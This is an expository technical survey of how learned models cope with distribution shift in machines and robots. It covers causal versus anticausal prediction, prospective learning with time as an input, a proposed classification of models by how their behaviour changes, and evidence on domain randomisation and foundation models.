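Retraining, adaptation and drift alarms all respond to a change after it has happened. Engineers often know useful things in advance, such as the equations that govern a machine or the rise in its load every Monday morning. Researchers have proposed building models around relations that stay fixed, giving models the time as an input, and classifying models by how their behaviour can change.

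### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that the harm from a distribution shift depends partly on whether a model predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. They write the effect $E$ of a cause $C$ as

$$E = \varphi(C, N),$$

where $N$ is noise unrelated to $C$. The function $\varphi$ and the noise determine $P(E \mid C)$, which they call the mechanism. Their main assumption is that the mechanism contains no information about $P(C)$, and vice versa, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. The principle of independent causal mechanisms extends this to many variables, each with its own mechanism for responding to its direct causes.

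Suppose a model predicts a pump's pressure from its motor speed. This is causal prediction, because speed causes pressure. If the factory runs the pump faster, the physical relationship between speed and pressure stays the same, so the change is covariate shift.

Anticausal prediction infers a cause from its effect, as when software estimates a bearing's true temperature from a sensor reading. Suppose the sensor's error is equally likely to be anything from −2 °C to 2 °C, and the bearing's temperature has always been equally likely to be anything from 70 °C to 90 °C. A reading of 91 °C then means the true temperature is between 89 °C and 90 °C, so the best estimate is 89.5 °C. If a heavier load extends the temperature range to 70–100 °C, the same reading means the true temperature is between 89 °C and 93 °C, and the best estimate is 91 °C. The sensor works as before, but $P(y \mid x)$ has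 changed because $P(y)$ has.

Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling $P(x \mid y)$, which is the stable part in anticausal problems, and then applying Bayes' rule with the new $P(y)$. In the earlier example of defective pumps, the 6 mm/s threshold raised an alarm for 80% of pumps about to fail and about 1% of healthy ones. If alarms rise from 18 to 50 per thousand weeks and those two percentages still hold, the new failure rate $q$ satisfies

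$$0.80\,q + 0.0101\,(1-q) = 0.050,$$

so $q$ is about 5%. The factory can work this out without waiting for outcomes. But the calculation fails if the extra alarms come from healthy pumps that now vibrate more, because $P(x \mid y)$ has then changed too. It also requires different failure rates to produce different alarm rates.

The direction of prediction also affects the value of unlabelled readings, which factories have plenty of. In causal prediction, under the independence assumption, knowing more about $P(x)$ gives no information about $P(y \mid x)$. In anticausal prediction it can help, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a supporting result: if a certain measure of dependence between the inputs and the relation is zero in the causal direction, it is positive in the anticausal direction. The 2012 paper proved no theorems, and its evidence on unlabelled data came from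 re-examining the results of three earlier studies.

A fitted model can stop working even if the mechanism stays the same. Suppose pressure in bar is the square of the motor speed, in revolutions per second, divided by 1,000. Between 45 and 55 revolutions per second, the straight line $2.5 + 0.1(x - 50)$ is within 0.025 bar of the true pressure. At 80 revolutions per second, the line gives 5.5 bar, but the true pressure is 6.4. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from finite data may favour a simple function that fits only where training inputs were common.

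### A spring with a new stiffness

A mechanism can itself change, and engineers may then need to refit only a small part of the model. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, use the example of a mass attached to a spring and a damper. The force needed to hold the mass at a stretch of $x$ metres, or to move it steadily through that point at $v$ metres per second, is

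$$F = kx + cv,$$

where $k$ is the spring's stiffness and $c$ describes the damper. If a technician fits a harder spring, $k$ changes, but $c$ and the form of the equation stay the same.

Suppose the old spring had $k = 200$ N/m, so holding it at a stretch of 5 cm took 10 N. The new one takes 6 N at 2 cm. That measurement gives $k = 300$ N/m, and the equation then predicts 15 N at 5 cm and 30 N at 10 cm. A model that had learned a separate force for every stretch would need new data for each one. The change of spring is concept drift, but updating $k$ is enough to correct the equation. Neural-Fly similarly kept its aerodynamic features fixed and updated only the coefficients for the wind.

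Ullrich and colleagues point out that wear severe enough to deform a part can make the equations themselves wrong. If someone overstretches the new spring and leaves it 1 cm longer, the holding force becomes $300(x - 0.01)$. A model that can adjust only $k$ would fit $k = 240$ N/m to a measurement at 5 cm. It would then predict 4.8 N at 2 cm, where the true force is 3 N.

### Hidden variables, images and people

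Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no hidden variable influences both the cause and the effect. Even a hidden variable that affects only the outcome can make a fixed law look like concept drift. A car's braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. At 20 m/s, the distance is about 25 metres on a dry road with $\mu = 0.8$ and 68 metres on a slippery one with $\mu = 0.3$. The law is the same on both roads, but a model that receives only the speed would need a different prediction for each. Ullrich and colleagues give road friction as an example of a quantity that engineers want to know but can seldom observe.

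They also note that causal methods are hard to apply to images. A camera supplies millions of pixel values, none of which is a causal variable like a pedestrian's position or a puddle's depth. Object recognition is also usually anticausal, meaning that it infers a cause from its effect, because the object produces the image.

Human behaviour is even harder to model, because no physical law determines how a driver responds to a gap in traffic. A causal model can represent some influences, such as the effect of a traffic light's colour on drivers. But if drivers learn that robotaxis always brake for them, the mechanism that determines how they respond changes.

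Many models also use both causes and effects as inputs, as the pump monitor does with heat and vibration. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies this case under covariate shift. Its method requires that whatever changes the setting does not directly influence the effects. A new load on the pump may meet this condition, but a new vibration sensor doesn't, because it directly changes the recorded vibration. The paper calls covariate shift an untestable assumption that already contains causal claims.

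In a machine with feedback control, a change in the mechanism can also change the distribution of inputs. If a worn pump delivers less pressure, its controller raises the motor speed to compensate. The higher speeds are therefore evidence that the relation between speed and pressure has changed, and an engineer who treated them as harmless covariate shift would miss the wear.

### Making time an input

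Some changes follow a pattern that a model can learn even if nobody knows the cause. The Future Learning Collective (2022), in *Prospective Learning*, proposed training models to anticipate such changes. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in a later paper also called *Prospective Learning*, developed the theory. Their data come from a stochastic process, a sequence of random records that may depend on one another and whose distribution may change. After $t$ records, the learner chooses a whole sequence of predictors $h = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$, one for every time step, including all future ones. Its prospective risk is the expected average loss over the future, given the records so far:

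$$R_t(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\limsup_{m\to\infty} A_m \;\Big|\; z_1,\dots,z_t\Big], \qquad A_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(y_{t+j},\, h_{t+j}(x_{t+j})\big).$$

Here $A_m$ is the average loss over the next $m$ steps, and the limsup is its limit if the average converges. Ordinary ERM would use the same predictor at every step.

In their simplest example of a changing distribution, an outcome is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. A predictor that always answers 0 is wrong 20% of the time at odd steps and 80% at even steps, or half the time overall, as is one that always answers 1. When nobody has a model of the change, the usual approach is to track recent data, but this can be worse than guessing. A learner that repeats the latest outcome is wrong 68% of the time.

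A learner that treats odd and even steps separately can predict the more common outcome for each. After ten records it has five of each kind. It will choose wrongly for odd steps if three or more of their five outcomes were 1, which has a probability of about 5.8%. Its expected error rate is therefore 23.5%. The rate falls to 20.7% after 22 records and approaches 20%, the lowest possible. De Silva and colleagues also tried a learner that had to detect changes in the distribution itself. Its error rate also approached 20%, but more slowly.

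In practice, prospective ERM trains one model on both the time $s$ and the input $x_s$. The main theorem is that the risk of prospective ERM approaches the lowest achievable risk under two conditions. First, the set of candidate sequences must grow to include ones that are nearly as good as any possible sequence. Second, the loss on past records must become a reliable guide to future loss for all candidates at once. The formal version of this condition uses the highest of several running averages of past loss. The proof also assumes that the true process belongs to a finite family.

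The condition on past and future loss largely replaces the i.i.d. assumption. It allows the distribution to change, but the past must still show how well a sequence will do later. Records from two factories whose pumps had never vibrated above 5 mm/s could not meet this condition for both factories, with or without a clock.

The theorem gives no general rate of convergence. For a process that repeats every $T$ steps, De Silva and colleagues show that $16T/\varepsilon^2$ records are enough for a risk within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. With hourly readings, a yearly cycle and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 14 million records, or 1,600 years. The bound is so large because it treats each hour of the year as a separate problem. A model that assumed a smooth seasonal curve should need far less data, provided the curve really is smooth.

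### Experiments with predictable change

De Silva and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem in which the correct labels swapped every 20 steps. They also tested it on handwritten digits and on small photographs, cycling through four tasks and switching every ten steps. Neural networks with time as an input approached the lowest possible risk in all three cases. Three methods without a time input did not, although two of them updated continually during training.

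The comparison favours prospective learning. To compute the risk at time $t$, the researchers stopped training and used each method's latest predictor for all later steps. An online learner in a factory would keep updating, so its errors would jump after each swap and then fall. The experiments therefore don't show how much a time input would improve on continual updates.

De Silva and colleagues also gave the networks a suitable encoding of time, using sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. The tasks repeated every 40 steps, so some of the waves matched that period. If each step were an hour, the longest wave would last about two days, and none would match a weekly or yearly cycle. On the photographs, attaching the time to the image instead of to a later layer raised the risk by almost 0.2.

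In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) compared ways of encoding time. Waves worked best on a task that alternated, where powers of time ($t, t^2, t^3$ and so on) failed. The powers worked best when the boundary between two classes moved steadily in one direction. An engineer therefore has to guess the general form of the change before training.

The follow-up also found that the method still worked when records arrived irregularly, and that a version built from decision trees learned faster than the neural network. On the alternating task, training on stored records required about 250 records to reach the lowest risk. A network that could use each record only once needed nearly ten times as many, which matters for a small controller with little memory.

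In *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to learners that act. They proved that the risk approaches the lowest possible value under similar conditions, but how many records this takes is an open problem. In their test, an agent moved along a track of seven cells and collected rewards that appeared at two of them on a fixed schedule. Standard reinforcement learning methods, even with time as an input, either failed to reach the best policy or took far longer than their method. The agent's moves never changed the reward schedule, so the test provides little evidence about a controller that wears out its own machine.

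### When change has no learnable pattern

Knowing the time doesn't help predict changes that don't depend on it. De Silva and colleagues describe an outcome that switches between 0 and 1 with probability 0.9 at each step. Predicting a switch gives an error rate of 10% for the next step. The error rises to 18% two steps ahead and about 45% ten steps ahead, because the occasional failures to switch accumulate. Over the whole future, no predictor fixed in advance can have an average error rate below 50%.

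If near-term errors matter more, a learner can still benefit from the current state. When each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the lowest possible risk falls to 0.357. De Silva and colleagues reached this level by estimating the switching probability and using it to project forward from the latest outcome. Networks with a time input did no better than ones without it in their tests on image and synthetic tasks that switched in the same random way.

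Many mechanical failures resemble this case. If a seal fails at random, a model cannot use the date to predict the failure, although vibration may give a few hours' warning. The Future Learning Collective conjectured that some sequences of distributions are too complex for any learner to anticipate from finite data.

A model can also tie a real pattern to the wrong measure of time. In the first section's example, wear raised a pump's average vibration from 2 mm/s by 0.1 mm/s a month. A model that used the date would predict 5.6 mm/s in month 36. If a technician fitted a new bearing in month 30, the true average that month would be 2.6 mm/s. Hours of operation since the last repair would be a better input than the date, but choosing it requires knowledge of the machine. De Silva and colleagues say it "remains to be seen" which real applications will benefit from prospective learning.

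### Static, non-stationary and dynamic systems

Control engineers usually classify a system before they analyse it, because different kinds of system need different tests. Ullrich and colleagues propose doing the same for learned models, which they call "data control". They divide models into three classes by how a model's own input-output relation, $P(y \mid x)$, can change during use.

| Class | Definition | Example |
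|---|---|---|
| Static | $P(y \mid x)_{t+1} = P(y \mid x)_t$ at all times | Ordinary feed-forward network |
| Non-stationary | $P(y \mid x)_t = f(x_t)$, with no internal memory | Transformer |
| Dynamic | $P(y \mid x)_{t+1} = f(P(y \mid x)_t, h_t)$, with memory $h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_t)$ | Recurrent network |

A fixed vibration threshold is static because it always classifies a reading of 6 mm/s the same way. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes a sequence of readings and computes how much weight to give each one, so its response to the latest reading depends on the others in the same input. A recurrent network updates an internal state after every reading, so its response can depend on all the readings since its last reset.

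In safety analysis, engineers can test a static or non-stationary model by supplying chosen inputs in any order. For a dynamic model, they also have to consider what happened before each input. During monitoring, an unexpected change in the input-output relation is a warning sign in a static model but may be normal in a transformer.

A transformer can need as many tests as a recurrent network. If a reading can take 100 values, a recurrent network that has processed ten readings has $100^{10}$ possible histories, and a transformer that takes ten readings at once has just as many possible inputs. The transformer's advantage is that engineers can reproduce a failure by supplying the same ten readings, whereas a recurrent network's failure may depend on a reading from last month.

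Ullrich and colleagues also define properties to test. A model is robust if its input-output relation stays the same across specified conditions, such as a permitted range of sensor noise. It is sensitive if the relation changes by a specified amount when it should, such as when a car's load increases. Only dynamic models need a separate stability test, which checks how their behaviour settles after a disturbance.

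### Problems with the classification

The paper offers a framework but no experiments, and leaves implementation and evaluation to future research. There is therefore no evidence yet that engineers who use these classes find more faults or build safer machines.

One of the definitions also contains a mathematical slip. Ullrich and colleagues write that a static model assumes a stationary underlying process, with $dP(y \mid x)/dt$ equal to a constant, but their own definition requires this rate to be zero. If the probability of failure at 6 mm/s started at 10% and rose by one percentage point a month, the rate would be constant, but the probability would be 22% after a year, and a static model would be increasingly wrong.

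A model's class also depends on what the engineer counts as its input $x$. A transformer with fixed parameters always gives the same output distribution for the same complete sequence, so it is static if $x$ is the whole sequence. It is non-stationary only if $x$ is the latest reading and the rest of the sequence is treated as context.

The class changes again if a car's software saves a transformer's notes about the road surface and includes them in the transformer's next input. The transformer's parameters stay the same, but the complete system is now dynamic because it has a memory that each input can update. A false note about ice could affect the car's driving long after the sensor reading that caused it. Ullrich and colleagues classify a network with readable and writable attention memory as dynamic, and advise engineers to examine the specific architecture instead of relying on its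 general type. In a case like the car's, engineers would also need to examine the software around the network.

A more serious weakness of the stability test is that a model can pass it while its input-output relation moves by the same amount at every step. The test measures each movement using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and requires that this distance never grow except when conditions change. If a model's predictions are normally distributed and their average shifts by 0.1 standard deviations per step, the divergence is 0.005 every time. After 100 steps the average has moved by ten standard deviations, and the model still counts as stable. The adaptive controller that Rohrs and colleagues studied failed after a similar slow drift in its gain. Engineers would also have to limit the total movement, as projection does for a controller's parameters.

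## Does broader training data remove the problem?

A model with a time input can predict only changes that follow a pattern in its training data. A more ambitious proposal is to train one large model on so many machines, places and conditions that few situations in use fall outside its training data.

### The argument for coverage

An environment is a setting a machine can work in, such as one factory, one home or one wind strength. A model trained in a single environment faces a distribution shift as soon as it moves to another. A model trained in thousands will still meet new ones, but they will differ from the training environments the way one person's handwriting differs from another's. If a new environment comes from the same distribution over environments as the training ones, the i.i.d. assumption holds again, with whole environments rather than single readings as the independent draws.

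The model can also adjust to each environment without retraining. Suppose temperature sensors have offsets between −2 °C and 2 °C, and the model's input includes a few comparisons with a reference thermometer. By training on many sensors, the model can learn to work out the offset from the comparisons and subtract it. For a new sensor, the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. Researchers call this in-context learning. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a transformer trained on movement histories from varied simulations. It then controlled a humanoid robot as it walked outdoors and coped with disturbances, with no weight updates.

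The argument for broader training data is strong, because inferring current conditions from a few readings can be much faster than detecting drift and retraining. But engineers then have to count environments rather than readings when they evaluate a model. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a fixed model's average score across 100 randomly chosen environments a margin of error of about 0.14 at 95% confidence, however many readings each environment supplies.

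### Randomising the simulator

Collecting data from real environments is expensive, so roboticists often use simulated ones. Domain randomisation varies the simulator at random during training, so that the real world may look to the model like "just another variation" (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017). Their paper, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, describes a detector trained only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

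Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics instead. Their simulated arm learned to push a puck to a target on a table. The simulator had 95 random parameters, including the masses of the arm's parts, the puck's friction and the table's height. Training maximised the average reward over all these variations:

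$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[G(\pi,\mu)\big],$$

where $G(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with parameters $\mu$, and $\rho$ is the distribution of those parameters. The policy was a recurrent network, so it could use the effects of its earlier actions to infer how the arm and puck behaved. It performed about as well on a real arm as in simulation, with no further training.

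Simulation has an advantage over the expert recordings used in behaviour cloning because the policy controls the simulated machine during training, so the data include the consequences of its own mistakes. However, the simulator has to be roughly right already. He and Xu cite a four-legged robot for which randomising the simulated physics wasn't enough until researchers had improved the model of its motors.

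### The price of one policy for every machine

Suppose a robot arm is $x$ centimetres from its target, and the command $-Kx$ moves it by $-gKx$. The responsiveness $g$ is 1 with a heavy load and 3 with no load. After one step, the remaining distance is $(1-gK)x$. A policy fitted to the heavy load can use $K = 1$ and reach the target in one step, but without the load the same policy overshoots and doubles the distance at each step. If one value of $K$ must work for both loads, the best choice for the worst case is 0.5, which halves the distance at each step. The loaded arm then needs seven steps to cover 99% of the distance.

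A policy with memory can avoid most of this loss in performance. It can begin with $K = 0.5$, calculate $g$ from the arm's movement, and use $K = 1/g$ for the next command. Without noise, the arm reaches the target in two steps.

Walking robots show a similar trade-off. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) found that unnecessary randomisation could make a four-legged robot's policy more cautious with little gain in robustness. They concluded that randomisation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. Policies trained without randomised physics worked on the real robot, but with stiffer motor control, or without an estimate of the body's speed, randomisation alone couldn't make the policies transfer.

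Too little variation can also be harmful. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three ranges of variation for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow range, 0.20 m/s with the middle one and 0.27 m/s with the wide one. He and Xu point out that caution is worthwhile when engineers don't know the target conditions and failure is expensive.

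### Do special training methods help?

Engineers with data from several environments could pool it and use ERM. Researchers in domain generalisation, the study of how to train for unseen environments, have proposed many alternatives. A typical one adds a penalty that favours patterns shared by all the training environments.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing such methods under equal conditions, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of selecting the final model. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods of the time on all seven datasets. One explanation, proposed in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), is that the penalty may make the model fit its training data worse, which then harms its performance everywhere.

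Later benchmarks complicated this result without reversing it. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, which uses shifts from real applications, such as images from new hospitals. Models did substantially worse in the new settings, and the specialised methods of the time didn't close the gap. In 2022, *OoD-Bench*, by Ye, Li and colleagues, criticised the field's poor understanding of its own test data. It separated shifts that bring new kinds of input, such as drawings instead of photographs, from shifts that break a misleading correlation. For example, if most failing pumps in the training photographs stood in dark rooms, a classifier could learn to recognise dark rooms instead of failing pumps. Methods that did well on one kind of shift had weaknesses on the other, so a benchmark's choice of datasets affects which method scores best.

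DomainBed results are also weak evidence about machinery, because all the benchmark's datasets consist of labelled images. None includes data from a sensor that ages or a controller that changes its own inputs.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robot foundation models apply the coverage argument on a large scale. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink" into movements. About 400 hours of their data came from wheeled two-armed robots in about 100 homes, but this data made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, written descriptions of subtasks and the web.

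The researchers tested the robots in three real homes that were absent from the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, and the researchers scored each task by the share of steps completed, averaged over ten trials. They report consistent success in all three homes.

To isolate the effect of coverage, the researchers also trained models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, but gave each model the same number of distinct examples. Performance in mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. With 104, it was similar to that of a model whose training data included the test homes. A model trained only on data from the test homes, without the other robots and tasks, did significantly worse. This is good evidence that broad data can be more useful than local data, although a model designed for a small local dataset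 might have performed better than the local one tested here.

The test in real homes is less conclusive. A robot that succeeds in all three of three randomly chosen homes could still, at 95% confidence, fail in up to 63% of homes. The test also used the same two types of robot as in training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar robot. Independent confirmation is scarce across robot learning. He and Xu examined one claim from each of 185 selected papers and found no independent replication of any.

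### Forecasting models on energy and industrial data

Time-series foundation models train on large collections of measurements from many fields, then forecast a new series from its recent values, usually without retraining. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with models fitted separately to each of 54 energy datasets. The best pretrained model, Chronos-2, had a clearly lower median error than XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, even though XGBoost had trained on each dataset's full history. About three weeks of recent readings were usually enough context. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on each dataset raised its median error from 0.472 to 0.599, perhaps through overfitting or forgetting.

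*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compares models that predict the next day's electricity demand in three regions, with or without forecasts of conditions such as temperature. Chronos-2 did best from past data alone. When the researchers added substantial noise to the forecasts of conditions, TimesNet, a neural network trained on local data, did better.

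In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) used a pretrained model called MOMENT to recognise worn turbofan engines in simulated data and faulty pumps from sound recordings. Small models fitted to normal data from the same kind of equipment did much better. The one for engines took up 14 kilobytes, compared with 138 megabytes for MOMENT. In the study's third task, forecasting electricity use in buildings, a pretrained model had the lowest error.

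The table compares the best local models with pretrained models used without fine-tuning. The demand figures are for New England. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random faulty case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Measure | Pretrained | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 energy datasets | Median relative error | 0.472 | 0.611 |
| Demand, past data only | Average error | 3.44% | 4.02% |
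| Demand, with exact future conditions | Average error | 1.92% | 1.91% |
| Demand, with noisy forecasts of conditions | Average error | 2.80% | 2.19% |
| Demand, with five times as much noise | Average error | 9.14% | 5.17% |
| Worn turbofans | AUROC | 0.731 | 0.957 |
| Faulty pumps | AUROC | 0.550 | 0.694 |

Chronos-2 made far larger errors when given the noisiest forecasts than when given none. The past conditions in its input were accurate, so nothing in the context showed that the forecast conditions were unreliable.

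A model with a low average error can also make large errors at the moments that matter most. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites traffic forecasts with an overall error of 3 mph but errors of nearly 11 mph when traffic changed from one state to another. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on data with realistic faults, such as sensor drift that spreads through a system. Pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data but also the most fragile under faults.

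### Had the models already seen the test data?

A pretrained model may do well on a public dataset because it was trained on that dataset. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 models and found that 94% of 401 datasets had been used to train or fine-tune at least one of them. A model can also gain an unfair advantage from training on a related series, such as one from a neighbouring rain gauge that recorded the same storm.

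Obermeier et al. and Kaljevic et al. each checked their test data against the published lists of training data and found no overlap. Undisclosed overlap is still possible, but its effect may be modest. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared rain gauges in the training files of an earlier Chronos model with similar gauges that were not. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that any advantage from training on a gauge's own record was below about 6% of the model's loss. That result covers one family of models and one kind of data.

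A cleaner test uses measurements made after the models' release. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) applies this test to seven groups of series from 2026. Pretrained models did best in five groups, including weather and air quality. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from simply repeating past values. On Danish electricity data, a classical statistical method ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the best pretrained models. The electricity test covered only 48 hours from 1 January, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary week.

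The largest gains were on data about visits to Wikipedia pages, which also made up most of the training data for one of the model families. Testing on new data therefore rules out memorised answers but doesn't show how a model performs in an unfamiliar field.

### What coverage leaves out

Broad training helps most with conditions that vary widely in the training data and clearly affect the input, such as lighting, room layout, load or a measurable sensor offset. Rare conditions are harder because, as with the robotaxis' crash rates, they barely affect the average. A model with an average error rate of 1% can be wrong at most 10% of the time in an environment that makes up 10% of its training distribution, but it could be wrong every time in one that makes up 1%.

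Combinations of unusual conditions become rarer with each condition added. Suppose a fleet of cars encounters ten unusual conditions, each independently on 1% of trips. A million trips would include, on average, 10,000 with any given condition, 100 with any given pair, and one with any given set of three. About 44 of the 120 possible sets of three would never occur. Waymo likewise issued recalls over closed freeway lanes despite its millions of miles of driving. Engineers can simulate missing combinations if they think of them.

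More data also can't resolve an ambiguity in the inputs. Suppose 10% of the pumps in a training set have sensors that read too low. A reading of 5 mm/s precedes failure on those pumps and is harmless on the others, and nothing in the input shows which kind of sensor a pump has. The best prediction for that reading is a 10% chance of failure. In a factory where every sensor reads low, every pump with that reading is heading for failure, but the model still predicts 10%. Training on more pumps would only make the 10% estimate more precise. A reference measurement could show that a pump's sensor reads low.

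A change after the training date may fall outside the range of conditions the model has learned to infer. In the temperature example, every training sensor had an offset between −2 °C and 2 °C. An ideal model for those sensors would never estimate an offset above 2 °C, so if a damaged sensor read 5 °C too high, at least 3 °C of the error would remain. A change partway through the context causes a different problem, because the input then mixes data from old and new conditions. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) shows that transformers can in principle allow for a change at an unknown time, but its theory covers only a single change in a linear task. It also notes that developers usually design and train these models for contexts in which conditions stay the same.

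Releasing a model causes some of the later changes, such as drivers learning to cut in front of robotaxis, so data recorded before the release cannot include them.
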